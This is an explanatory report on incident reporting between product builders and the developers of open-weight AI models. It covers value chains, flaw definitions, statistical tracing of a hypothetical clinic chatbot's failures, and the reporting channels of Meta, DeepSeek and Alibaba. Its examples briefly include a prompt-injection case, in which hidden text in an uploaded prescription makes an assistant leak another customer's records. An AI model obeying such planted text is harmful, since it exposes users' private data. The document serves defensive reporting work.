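# Incident reporting between companies that build on open-access AI models and the developers of those models

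## How open-access models reach products, and why reports must travel back

An open-access AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who accepts the licence, free or commercial, can download the weights, run them on their own machines, alter them and build a product on them. The developer often never learns that the product exists. If the product harms someone, or its builder discovers that it could, the builder may have the only evidence of a fault in the model that also affects other products built on it. In incident reporting between the two companies, the builder sends that evidence to the developer, and the developer sends back a repair or a warning.

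The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, also uses the phrase more narrowly in its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). There, "incident reporting" means a formal notice to a government authority, and "information sharing" means a continuing exchange of safety knowledge that isn't prompted by a single event. A notice from a product company to a model developer fits neither definition well, because a particular event prompts it but it goes to another company, and often no rule requires it.

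### From the developer to the user

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, July 2024) maps how open-access models reach products. It came from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, which had held a workshop on the subject with GitHub, the code-hosting company, that April. Suppliers of computing power and training data come first in the chain. Next is the upstream developer, such as Meta with Llama 3 or IBM with its Granite models, which trains the model and releases the weights. Hosting platforms then make the weights available. Hugging Face both stores models and runs them for users, while GitHub only stores components.

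Adapters come next. They change a released model and often publish the result. Meditron, for instance, is a version of Llama trained further for medicine. A downstream integrator then puts the original or an altered model into a product, usually with its own instructions, filters and interface. It may sell the product through an app store or another distribution platform. The last group is the users, who might be patients or the staff of a finance company. Srikumar and colleagues warn against reading the map as a straight line. Some products involve no adapter, some steps repeat, and one company may fill several roles.

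Adapters can make the route very long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the lineage of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model. Five of these were fine-tunes (versions with additional training), and thirteen were quantizations, which store the weights at lower precision so that they run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, so the other 128 models all descend from those two. An integrator that picks a model from the last generation has several adapters between itself and IBM. The count includes only descendants whose makers documented the parent model.

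Models pass their weights down this tree. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights before further training, quantization or merging; a shared architecture or shared code is not enough. A fault in the weights can therefore pass to a derivative, though further training may remove it, hide it or add a new one. Documentation is passed on less reliably. Laufer and colleagues found a model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits, for only 67 per cent of the models. Cards also tend to get shorter from parent to child, and more of their text comes from templates or automatic generation. An integrator far down the tree may therefore have little information about whose model it is really using.

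### What each party can see and change

The table sets out the position of each party once the weights are public, largely following Srikumar and colleagues.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Public discussion, and whatever others report to it | Later versions, its official copies and its documentation |
| Adapter | Much the same, for its own derivative | Its own derivative |
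| Hosting platform that only offers downloads | Uploaders' accounts, model pages and complaints | Whether people can find and download the model there |
| Hosting platform that runs the model | How customers use the model on its service | Customers' access and the version it serves |
| Downstream integrator | Users' interactions and complaints | Its filters, its instructions, its choice of model and its own copy of the weights |
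| User | The product's output | Nothing in the model, but it can complain to the integrator |

The integrator is the party most likely to see a failure. Because it holds the weights, it can also retrain or replace its own copy of the model, which customers of closed models cannot do. Reporting to the developer still matters, partly because many integrators cannot make the repair themselves. Fine-tuning takes expertise and resources, and small firms may have neither. More importantly, a private repair helps only one product. Unless somebody tells the developer, everyone else who builds on the same weights keeps the fault, and the developer's next version may have it too.

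*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 Partnership on AI report by Pratt and Tanjaya, describes the path an incident report has to take. A user notices and documents the problem and tells the integrator. The integrator verifies it and informs the developer, who then has to analyse both the report and the model. Any of them can fail to do their part. Integrators may be unable to share their data because of privacy rules or worries about competitors, and participants in Pratt and Tanjaya's working groups complained of "finger-pointing" where nobody had agreed who was responsible for what.

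Much of this is easier when the developer keeps the weights and sells access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer then has usage logs and an account holder to contact, and any change it makes to the model reaches every customer at once. Pratt and Tanjaya contrast OpenAI, which could respond immediately to a report about GPT-4 on its API, with Meta, which could see little of what happened to Llama 3 after releasing it through Hugging Face. For the most advanced models offered through an API, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* assumes powers that a developer gives up in an open release. It says developers should verify customers' identity or eligibility, monitor use continuously, and have procedures to restrict a model to fewer uses, suspend it during repairs or retire it permanently.

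Closed access gives developers more means of oversight, but it does not guarantee good conduct. Customers can still misuse a closed model, and a developer with full logs may overlook a fault or keep quiet about it. Policymakers tend to know the closed arrangement better, as GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* noted when the map came out, but procedures that assume an account holder and a usage log will not work for weights on a server run by someone the developer does not know.

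An open model that a cloud company runs for its customers falls between the two. Pratt and Tanjaya's example is Mistral Large on Microsoft's Azure. An integrator using it has a supplier to call, and that supplier can monitor how customers use the model, withdraw it, or serve a different version. But the supplier is Microsoft, and Mistral learns only what Microsoft passes on. Pratt and Tanjaya caution that a host may be well placed to coordinate feedback but lack the agreements with other companies that it needs to do so legally. Changes on Azure also do not affect copies that people run elsewhere. It is unclear how many integrators prefer a cloud host to their own machines, so it is hard to know how much cloud hosting reduces the problem.

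### Flaws, incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

Companies need common words for what they are reporting, and four terms recur. The definitions here follow *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a shared reporting form built after surveying 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. Suppose a software firm builds an assistant for pharmacies on a version of an open model adapted for medical use.

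A *flaw* is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has occurred. For example, the firm has told its assistant never to give doses for infants, but the assistant gives them when asked in Portuguese. An *incident* is a real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation, such as a child falling ill after a parent follows one of those answers. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. For example, the firm may have installed a compressed version of the model that tends to drop warnings from long answers, and the pharmacies show those answers to customers without a pharmacist's check. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as hidden text in an uploaded prescription that makes the assistant disclose another customer's records.

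The boundaries between these terms are loose. Longpre and colleagues define hazard and vulnerability the same way, except that safety engineers use the first term and security specialists the second. "Flaw" is their broadest term and covers problems with or without an attacker. The choice of word matters because several of the reporting systems they surveyed accept only vulnerabilities. The pharmacy firm could be unable to report the infant doses through such a system, because no attacker was involved.

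Long chains create a further difficulty, because behaviour is a flaw only if it violates a policy, and each company in the chain may have a different one. The rule about infant doses is the firm's own. The adapter may have meant its model for doctors, who need those doses, and the upstream developer may have no policy on them. The same answer can therefore be a flaw in the product but normal behaviour for the model. If the firm reports only that the assistant broke the firm's rules, the developer has no reason to act, so the firm has to show which expectation of the model was not met.

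### What Partnership on AI asks of each party

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a voluntary framework that Partnership on AI released for public comment that October, was an early attempt to set out who should do what. Its 22 guidelines all address the developer and include one each on incident reporting, decommissioning and feedback across the value chain.

How much a developer should do depends on the model and the form of release. For advanced models with open weights, Partnership on AI's guidance website lists three minimum practices related to reporting. Developers should provide secure channels for outsiders to report safety incidents or concerns, notify regulators and partners of critical incidents according to set criteria, and monitor user feedback, which can include reading public forums and repositories. Partnership on AI acknowledges in a note that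 baseline responsibilities for incident reporting "are still emerging across stakeholders". The website has no incident-reporting guideline for specialised open models, such as a music generator. Developers of these models should still give application builders a clear feedback channel, but monitoring that feedback is only a recommendation.

The 2024 expansion, which Srikumar and colleagues set out in July, brought in the other parties. In November it became a checklist for open-access models within Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Developers, hosting platforms and integrators should each run a secure channel for outside reports and let their own staff report incidents responsibly. Adapters have a secondary, supporting role. For decommissioning, developers and hosting platforms should decide in advance when they would stop hosting a model or change its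 licence to limit further use, again with adapters in support. The checklist acknowledges that a developer effectively cannot decommission systems that others have built on weights it has already released.

Two weaknesses stand out for reports between companies. First, the adapter has the lightest duty, though it is often the next party up from the integrator and may have caused the fault. Srikumar and colleagues foresaw that this layer might need closer attention as it matured. Second, the entry on reporting covers whether channels exist but has little on how they should be used. It gives no deadline, no list of what a report should contain and no duty to reply. The closest it comes to requiring integrators to report upwards is a general line, under monitoring, that all actors should share information about the issues they identify. Partnership on AI itself observed that channels work only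 if people know about them and are willing to use them.

Partnership on AI does not appear to have revised the guidance since. The website lists no update after July 2024, and the latest entry on the *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page, which collects the programme's output, is from November 2024. The organisation has turned to measuring what developers do. Pratt and Tanjaya examined the practices of 12 developers as of November 2024. Between a quarter and a half monitored for incidents, few published summaries of what they found, and none systematically reported incidents to a third party.

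Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covered 13 developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). The earlier review covered only models from the United States and the European Union. Over a year, the leading developers made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest made limited progress. Developers prioritised feedback on security risks over broader safety concerns, which would favour the pharmacy firm's report of a hidden-text attack over its report about infant doses. For open models, the existing guidance was hard to put into practice, which reduced reporting. Both reviews rest largely on what developers make public, so they are better evidence of openness than of whether reports get through, and a company that handled integrators' reports well but privately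 would get little credit.

An integrator with a failing product and no contract with the model's developer therefore needs to know how its report can reach the developer, whether directly or through a host, an adapter or another intermediary. It also needs to know what the developer must do once the report arrives, and what would keep the two companies exchanging information when neither has promised the other anything.

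## Tracing a failure to the model and assembling the evidence

An integrator needs some reason to think a fault lies in the model before it can usefully report it. Many other parts of a product can fail, and several companies may have changed the weights before the integrator downloaded them. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts. It reports that contracts usually keep each party from seeing the others' data, so nobody can tell whether the harm came from the original model, the fine-tuning, the product or its setting, and each party can plausibly blame another.

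An integrator can download an open-access model's original weights and run the failing inputs on them without asking the developer for anything. It still cannot see how the developer trained the model, and Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that companies that modify a model may know too little about it to recognise the risks of their own changes. But the integrator does not need that knowledge to compare the original model's failure rate with that of its own version.

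A hypothetical case, with invented numbers, shows what tracing a failure involves. A software firm runs a chatbot for a group of clinics. Patients describe their symptoms, and the chatbot either books an appointment or tells them to call an ambulance. An upstream developer released the original model, another party fine-tuned it on medical text, and a volunteer compressed the result to 4 bits per weight. The firm downloaded the compressed file. One evening the chatbot offers a man with chest pain an appointment the following Tuesday. A nurse notices the booking and phones him in time.

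### Preserving the record and identifying the weights

The firm should save its logs before it changes anything, because it runs the model itself and nobody else has them. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend keeping the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with timestamps and version identifiers. For the clinic, this means the patient's messages, the system prompt (the firm's standing instructions, placed before every conversation), whatever the software fetched from the appointment calendar, and the model's answer both before and after filtering. Comparing the two versions of the answer can show whether the filter caused the failure. If the model wrote "call an ambulance" and a filter for alarming language removed the sentence, the model's developer has nothing to repair.

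Next the firm has to establish which weights it was running. It should record the revision, which is the repository's identifier for one exact version, and the file's hash, a short string that software computes from the contents and that changes if a single byte changes. The model's name is not enough, because an uploader can replace a file and keep the name. The firm should record the same details for each ancestor model it can find, back to the original release.

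Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but files with different hashes can still contain the same weights. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested compressed models from the library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. One of them had two byte-identical copies on Hugging Face under unrelated names. A third copy had a different hash, and only comparing the tensors, the arrays of numbers inside the file, could show that its weights were exactly the same. An integrator that sees the same failure in a seemingly different copy may therefore have tested the same model twice.

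An integrator that uses a cloud host has no model file to hash. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that hosts may compress or fine-tune a model, add safety layers or alter prompts while keeping the model's name. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a host's inference software (the program that runs the model) or its way of splitting text into tokens can also change the model's behaviour, even when the weights are right. *DiFR* (2025) tested five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 2,000 prompts and found that they differed substantially in how closely they matched a reference copy. Some of these differences are harmless, but a customer should still ask its host for the model's revision and precision, and repeat its own test on a copy it has downloaded.

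The firm then lists everything added to the original model: the fine-tuning, the compression, the system prompt, the filters, the chatbot's tools, and the inference software and its settings. Entries that look minor can matter a great deal. Patodiya found two compressed coding models that lacked a chat template, the pattern of markers that separates instructions, questions and replies. The software used a generic template instead, and most answers continued into invented conversation. With the right template, the models solved 98 and 101 of 164 programming tasks, up from 16 and 18.

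A prompt can do similar damage without changing the weights. Ezell and colleagues describe how an edit to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to raise a claim about South African politics in unrelated conversations. Tools can also fail, so if the clinic's calendar returned an error that evening, the chatbot may have been reacting to it.

### Rerunning the failure on the original model

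Rerunning the man's conversation once would settle little. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, the answer may vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server often processes several users' requests together, and that the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic, which can change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces further variation to the type and number of processors, mainly when they calculate at lower precision.

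So the firm has to compare failure rates. Suppose it writes 2,000 different messages in which patients describe emergencies, and sends each one once to the product and once to the original model. It runs the original model with the uncompressed weights, the developer's own template and recommended settings, and one plain instruction that states the emergency rule. This setup leaves out everything that the firm, the volunteer and the adapter contributed to the product. A failure is any answer that does not tell the patient to call an ambulance. The table gives two possible results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

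| Failures in the product | Failures on the original weights | Difference in percentage points | Where the result points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 2,000, or 3.0% (2.3 to 3.8) | 16 of 2,000, or 0.8% (0.5 to 1.3) | 2.2 (1.4 to 3.0) | The adaptation |
| 18 of 2,000, or 0.9% (0.6 to 1.4) | 16 of 2,000, or 0.8% (0.5 to 1.3) | 0.1 (−0.5 to 0.7) | The original model |

The intervals for single rates use Wilson's method, which suits rare events better than the simplest formula does. For the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, an approximate 95% interval is

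(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

In the first row the square root is 0.0043, which gives 0.022 ± 0.0084. The interval is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation and something in the adaptation has made the chatbot worse. But the original model also failed 16 times. The upstream developer should hear about those failures, even though the larger problem comes from the adaptation.

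In the second row, the interval includes zero, but this does not show that the two rates are equal. The product's failure rate could be 0.7 points higher, which would make it nearly double the original's. The firm would need about 130,000 messages for each model to reliably tell 0.8 per cent from 0.9 per cent. The original model is implicated because it fails on its own, at a rate that is probably at least 0.5 per cent. The firm should also look at which messages failed and rerun those several times. If the product and the original fail on different messages, the fine-tuning may have fixed one fault and introduced another.

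All of this assumes the runs are independent. If the firm had sent 40 messages 50 times each, it would still have 2,000 runs but much less information, since a message that fails once is likely to fail again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ at 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so the 2,000 runs give about as much information as 340 independent ones. The interval in the first row would then extend from 0.2 to 4.2 points.

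Grading errors can distort the failure count as much as sampling can. If the firm uses another model to grade the answers and that model wrongly fails 1 per cent of the good ones, it will add about 20 false failures to the 16 real ones. A person should therefore check every apparent failure and a sample of the passes. Patodiya checked an automatic scorer in roughly this way and found that it had failed every model on one task, although most of the answers contained the standard solution.

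### Finding the change responsible

If the result resembles the first row, the firm can restore the changes one at a time, starting with the fine-tuned weights before compression, then the compressed file, then the prompt, filters and tools. Each step needs its own set of runs. Existing research suggests which changes might have caused the failure, but it cannot replace the test.

Medical fine-tuning often makes a model less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, gave the general model Qwen3-32B a score of 6.40 and a medical version 4.85, and found a smaller drop in a pair of 8-billion-parameter models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports declines in three families of medical models but a consistent improvement in a fourth. Safety can also vary between models fine-tuned on the same data. In *Harmfulness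 Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), three versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same harmless instructions with different random seeds complied with 34, 47 and 59 per cent of harmful requests. A version trained on medical examination questions complied with 1.4 per cent.

The effects of compression are just as uneven. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models of a size that a clinic might run on one graphics card. Storing the weights at 8 bits lowered their scores on multiple-choice tests by at most 1.9 per cent. At 4 bits, one medical model's score on a test of broad medical knowledge fell by 19.7 per cent, while another's did not fall. Qwen2.5-7B's score on conversations about emergencies, the clinic firm's concern, fell by 27 per cent at 4 bits. But that figure rests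 on 19 conversations, and the 95% interval for the uncompressed score alone ran from 0.09 to 0.49. The firm has reason to suspect the compressed file, but not enough evidence to conclude that it caused the failure.

Each comparison also needs a reference copy that differs only in the change under test. Patodiya's study covered 305 model files in the Ollama library, 291 of them compressed. Seven files, all compressed, barely worked or did not work at all. An earlier version of the study compared five of them with working copies from another distributor and concluded that the library's conversions were defective. But that distributor had used calibration, in which sample text guides the rounding of the weights. When Patodiya compressed the original weights without calibration, the results matched the library's five files exactly and failed in the same way. The library had converted the files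 correctly, but with a method that did not suit those models. A complaint about corrupted uploads would have led the registry to look for damage that did not exist.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) includes one sound comparison and one unsound one. The sound one tests a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B against the original Qwen3-8B. When a patient's account contradicted the clinical findings, the original abandoned 27 per cent of its correct judgments and the fine-tuned version abandoned 50 per cent (14 of 28). The sample is small, but the original model is the right baseline. The unsound comparison tests the effect of compression by setting a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-Max. These are different models, so the gap between them could have causes other than compression.

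### How many runs it takes to see a rare fault

The developer will probably want to see the failure for itself, and the integrator should say how many attempts that may take. If a fault appears in a proportion p of independent runs, the chance that it stays hidden in one run is 1 − p, and the chance that it stays hidden in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% probability of seeing it at least once, that chance must be no more than 5%:

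(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − p) is negative. For a fault rate of 1 per cent, n is 299. At 0.1 per cent it is 2,995, and at 0.01 per cent it is almost 30,000. When p is small, 3/p is a good estimate of n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

In the clinic case the original model fails in 0.8 per cent of runs, so the developer would need 373 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. An engineer who tried only 20 messages would have an 85 per cent chance of seeing none. The formula can also put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the developer completes 2,000 runs without a failure, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.15 per cent for similar messages on the same set-up, though the fault may still exist.

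### What a usable report contains

Several competing forms exist for standardising such reports, but the contents depend largely on what someone needs to reproduce the failure. The following list adapts the recommendations of Ezell and colleagues for a report from an integrator.

| Item | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|
| Name, revision and file hash of the model in the product and of each known ancestor | To test the right weights and to match the report with others about them |
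| Every later change, and who made it | To judge what else could explain the failure and who else should know |
| Inference software, precision, chat template, temperature and random seed | To recreate the conditions, since any of these can produce or hide the fault |
| Failing inputs, with the answers before and after filtering | To see what the model itself produced |
| Numbers of runs and failures in the product and on the original weights | To separate the model's fault from the product's |
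| How the integrator chose the inputs and graded the answers | To check for errors, including a sample biased towards failure |
| The rule or published claim that the behaviour breaks | To see why this is a flaw in the model and not only in the product |
| Actual or possible harm, and whether the product is still running | To decide how quickly to act |
| Repairs already tried, and their results | To avoid repeating work and perhaps to find the cause |
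| A contact, and limits on sharing the report | To ask questions and to warn others without breaking a confidence |

If the product is an agent, which takes actions through other software, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds to the list the agent's permissions, its memory state, its connections to other agents and the messages they exchanged. An agent may assemble its tools and data sources as it runs, so the conditions that caused the incident may never have existed during testing.

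Most of these items take little effort to record at the time but may be impossible to recover a month later. A small example from Patodiya's study suggests that recording them is worthwhile. A stranger on GitHub reproduced one of the failures on a different kind of machine with newer software, and noted the file's registry identifier and that the output was the same each time. They also suggested that missing calibration was the cause, and Patodiya's test confirmed this for that file.

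### What downstream developers do about safety problems

Few integrators seem to go this far. The most direct evidence comes from Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They interviewed 18 people who build software on pre-trained models, recruiting 13 through Hugging Face and five through their own contacts. They then surveyed 86 practitioners through a paid research platform. Finally, they sorted all 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, by the concerns the interviewees raised.

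Between 78 and 97 per cent of the practitioners surveyed rated each safety concern as very or extremely important, but their habits were weaker. On a four-point scale, where four meant treating a practice as a critical task, the two lowest scores were for collecting users' feedback about safety (2.86) and keeping clear documentation (2.93). About 13 per cent never collected such feedback. An integrator relies on users' feedback to learn of a failure and on documentation to trace it.

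When the interviewees did find a problem, they rewrote prompts, filtered outputs, checked their own fine-tuning, retrained or switched to another model. Gao and colleagues do not list telling the model's developer among the practices they found, although eight interviewees said they relied on the companies behind their models to work safely. This suggests that reporting may be uncommon, but it does not measure how often people report. The survey asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, so it would have missed reporting if only a minority did it.

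The obstacles practitioners named would make reporting hard even for people who want to report. Poor documentation of models and a shortage of staff tied for the highest score, at 4.26 out of five. About 83 per cent agreed that models were difficult to monitor and maintain, which Gao and colleagues say includes the difficulty of reproducing a safety problem.

Of the recorded incidents, 50 per cent involved unreliable models, 32 per cent harmful, biased or inappropriate output, and 31 per cent irresponsible or unintended use, the concern that practitioners had rated lowest (an incident could count under more than one heading). Gao and colleagues take the high number of failures as a sign that awareness does not lead to effective action. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because people other than these practitioners built the systems in the database, some of which were self-driving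 cars. The interviews and survey are better evidence, though they have their own bias. Only 13 of the 667 Hugging Face users the researchers contacted gave an interview, and people who volunteer an hour to discuss their work may well be more conscientious than those who do not.

### Why integrators hold back

An integrator that has traced a fault to the model may still not report it. In the clinic case, the most obvious reason is privacy, because the best evidence is a patient's account of his symptoms. Ezell and colleagues propose that a report contain redacted logs, while the company keeps the full logs in case an investigation needs them. The company could also replace the real conversation with invented messages that produce the same failure.

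The firm should run the redacted or invented messages and report how often the model fails on them, because if the disorder of the real message triggered the failure, a clean substitute may not. Shen and colleagues found that seven models performed almost equally well on tidy clinical cases but diverged sharply when the same cases contained irrelevant detail, emotional language or contradictions. The 2,000 messages in the clinic case are already invented, so the firm can send them without exposing a patient. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether this makes companies more willing to report.

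The firm may also not want to reveal trade secrets such as its system prompt or the names of its clients, particularly if the developer sells medical products too. It doesn't have to when the fault lies in the original model. The 16 failures occurred without the firm's prompt, tools or data, and anyone can repeat the test. A fault in the adaptation is harder to report, because the adapter or the volunteer may need to know more about the product. A confidentiality agreement can help, although The Future Society's experts thought that confidentiality terms, like fear of competition law, discouraged companies from sharing safety information. They suggested legal protection for companies that share it.

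Of the reasons companies don't report incidents, fear of liability has the most evidence. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) drew on eight years of running the AI Incident Database to explain why companies had not contributed as he had hoped. A company may have to hand over a written record of harm in a lawsuit, and a frank account of what went wrong is what a claimant's lawyer wants most. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting in nine other industries and found that people and companies commonly named legal uncertainty and liability among their main reasons for not reporting. Some firms may keep fewer records so that they have less to disclose.

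One reply is a non-admission clause, which states that the sender does not accept fault by reporting. It is easy to add and may calm the firm's lawyers, but neither Wei and Heim nor McGregor cites a study that tests it. The nearest evidence is a survey, cited by Wei and Heim, about a much stronger protection. In it, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from disclosure in court. Two companies cannot create that shield by agreement, because the injured patient is not a party to it. The survey also measured physicians' stated intentions, which may differ from their behaviour.

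McGregor advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make the clinic's product safer, but it might also mean that the evidence is never shared outside the company. He also observes that many companies already collect bug reports and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without describing a harm. These may be a more useful starting point for reports between companies. The clinic firm can send the developer its test results on the original weights as a flaw report, without mentioning the man with chest pain. The developer then learns less about the severity of the problem but can still reproduce it.

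The integrator does the work of gathering this evidence, but most of the benefit goes to others. Computing is the smaller part of that work. Patodiya's 15-task test took a median of 30 seconds per model on one consumer graphics card, and at that speed 4,000 short answers would take little more than two hours. Writing the messages, checking the answers and tracing the model's ancestry could take days of skilled work, and Gao and colleagues' respondents said they lacked staff. Once the integrator has switched to a better file, its product works and it gains nothing further from reporting the failure. It may tell only the volunteer who made the file, or no one. In a European poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 26 per cent told the manufacturer.

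Experience in transport suggests that protecting reporters from punishment will not be enough to overcome this. The American aviation scheme that Wei and Heim describe removes reporters' identities, limits the regulator's use of reports against them and regularly sends back warnings about hazards. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway scheme modelled on it, with the same independent operator, attracted 23 of some 800 companies, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. The two industries differ in many ways, so we cannot tell from this comparison which feature made the difference. But a developer that asks integrators for days of unpaid work should at least tell them what it did with the results.

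## Reporting channels run by model developers and hosting platforms

An integrator with a usable report has to find someone who will take it. Developers publish some contacts for complaints about misuse, such as someone else's scam that uses the model, where the developer can act against the person responsible, and others for security faults that an attacker could exploit. The clinic firm needs a contact for faults in the model itself, because nobody was misusing or attacking the chatbot when it failed. If the firm writes to a misuse address, the people who read the message may be unable to rerun its test, and they might even take the message as an admission that the firm used the model for something the developer forbids.

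### Meta's channels for Llama and Muse Glimmer

Meta has separate channels for reporting different kinds of problems with its Llama models. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* lists four: a GitHub issue page for problems with the model, a form for risky output, the company's bug bounty for bugs and security concerns, and an email address for violations of the policy or unlicensed use. A copy of the Llama 4 policy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, lists the same four. Neither list gives a time for Meta to reply.

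If the clinic's chatbot were based on Llama, the GitHub page would be the best place for the firm to report its evidence. The firm could post its invented messages and the failure rate on the original weights, and other integrators could repeat the test. But anyone can read the page, including people who might exploit a fault. If an answer is itself dangerous, the firm could instead use the form for risky output, though the policy does not explain what Meta does with submissions.

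The bug bounty has much more detailed rules and a narrower scope. Meta accepts reports of privacy and security faults in its language models, such as a method for extracting training data, and pays at least $500 for those it chooses to reward. It confirms receipt when the reporter submits the form and promises to investigate and answer every valid report, but it sets no deadline and warns that a follow-up may take some time. Meta reserves the right to publish reports. It rejects reports of ordinary software bugs that pose no security or privacy risk, which would probably exclude the clinic's failures.

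The bounty's rules do not make clear whether it covers a downloaded copy of Llama. They refer to Meta's large language models in general, but the only eligible target listed under Meta AI is its website. The programme excludes most faults in other companies' products and accepts the rest only if they could affect Meta's own systems or user data. So the pharmacy firm whose assistant disclosed customers' records could not expect Meta to accept a report about the assistant. The firm would have a better case if it reproduced the hidden-text attack on the original weights, without its own software.

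Meta depends on such reports because it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless someone shares them, as its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms.

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on consumer hardware, under the standard Apache 2.0 licence. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, directs all feedback, comments and bug reports to Meta's page on Hugging Face. It does not list the separate routes for reporting risky output and misuse that Llama users have. Integrators could presumably still report a security fault through the bug bounty, but only if they already knew about it.

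Meta has also used the model card to tell integrators about a problem. Early versions of the Muse Glimmer files had a chat template that could give the model conflicting instructions about how long to reason. Meta corrected the template and added a note asking people to download the files again. An integrator with no reason to revisit the page would probably have missed the note.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers

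Fewer details are public about the Chinese developers' channels. The best comparison is *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), in which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Meta and six others submitted their own answers, while CRFM compiled those for DeepSeek, Alibaba and the remaining four from what it could find.

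DeepSeek's website has a button for reporting a vulnerability, which opens an email to the company's security address. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which assessed the R1 model, found no policy on how DeepSeek handles these emails. The terms for DeepSeek's API give a second address for complaints and suggestions about that service. The terms of use also forbid people to test DeepSeek's systems for vulnerabilities without permission. An integrator that tests downloaded weights on its own machines does not use those systems, and R1's MIT licence lets it modify the model freely. Still, Stanford CRFM found no promise from DeepSeek, Meta or Alibaba not to sue people who investigate their models in good faith. DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 models in April 2026, after this assessment, and its reporting arrangements may have changed by then.

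Alibaba's case matters more for long chains, because developers have built over 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen models on Hugging Face. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* looked at Qwen 3 and found no bug bounty, no process for disclosing flaws and no protocol for reporting incidents. It did find a way to rate answers in Qwen Chat, Alibaba's own chatbot, but that is of little use to a firm with a different product. Alibaba also has a usage policy for Qwen, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model cards do not refer to it. An integrator that reads only the card would therefore miss any contact in the policy.

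The table compares the three companies' channels. "None found" describes the result of Stanford CRFM's search in 2025.

| Model | Channel | What it accepts | Does it cover downloaded weights? | Reply and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GitHub issue page | Problems with the model | Yes | No reply time; reports are public |
| Llama | Output feedback form | Risky content | Yes | No reply time; publication not stated |
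| Llama | Meta's bug bounty form | Security and privacy faults | Unclear | Immediate receipt, no deadline for a reply; Meta may publish |
| Llama | LlamaUseReport@meta.com | Misuse and unlicensed use | Yes | No reply time; publication not stated |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta's Hugging Face page | Feedback, comments and bugs | Yes | No reply time; discussions are public |
| DeepSeek-R1 | security@deepseek.com | Vulnerabilities, not defined further | Not stated | None found |
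| DeepSeek's API | api-service@deepseek.com | Complaints and suggestions | No, the API only | None found |
| Qwen 3 | Ratings in Qwen Chat | Opinions on answers | No, the chatbot only | None found |

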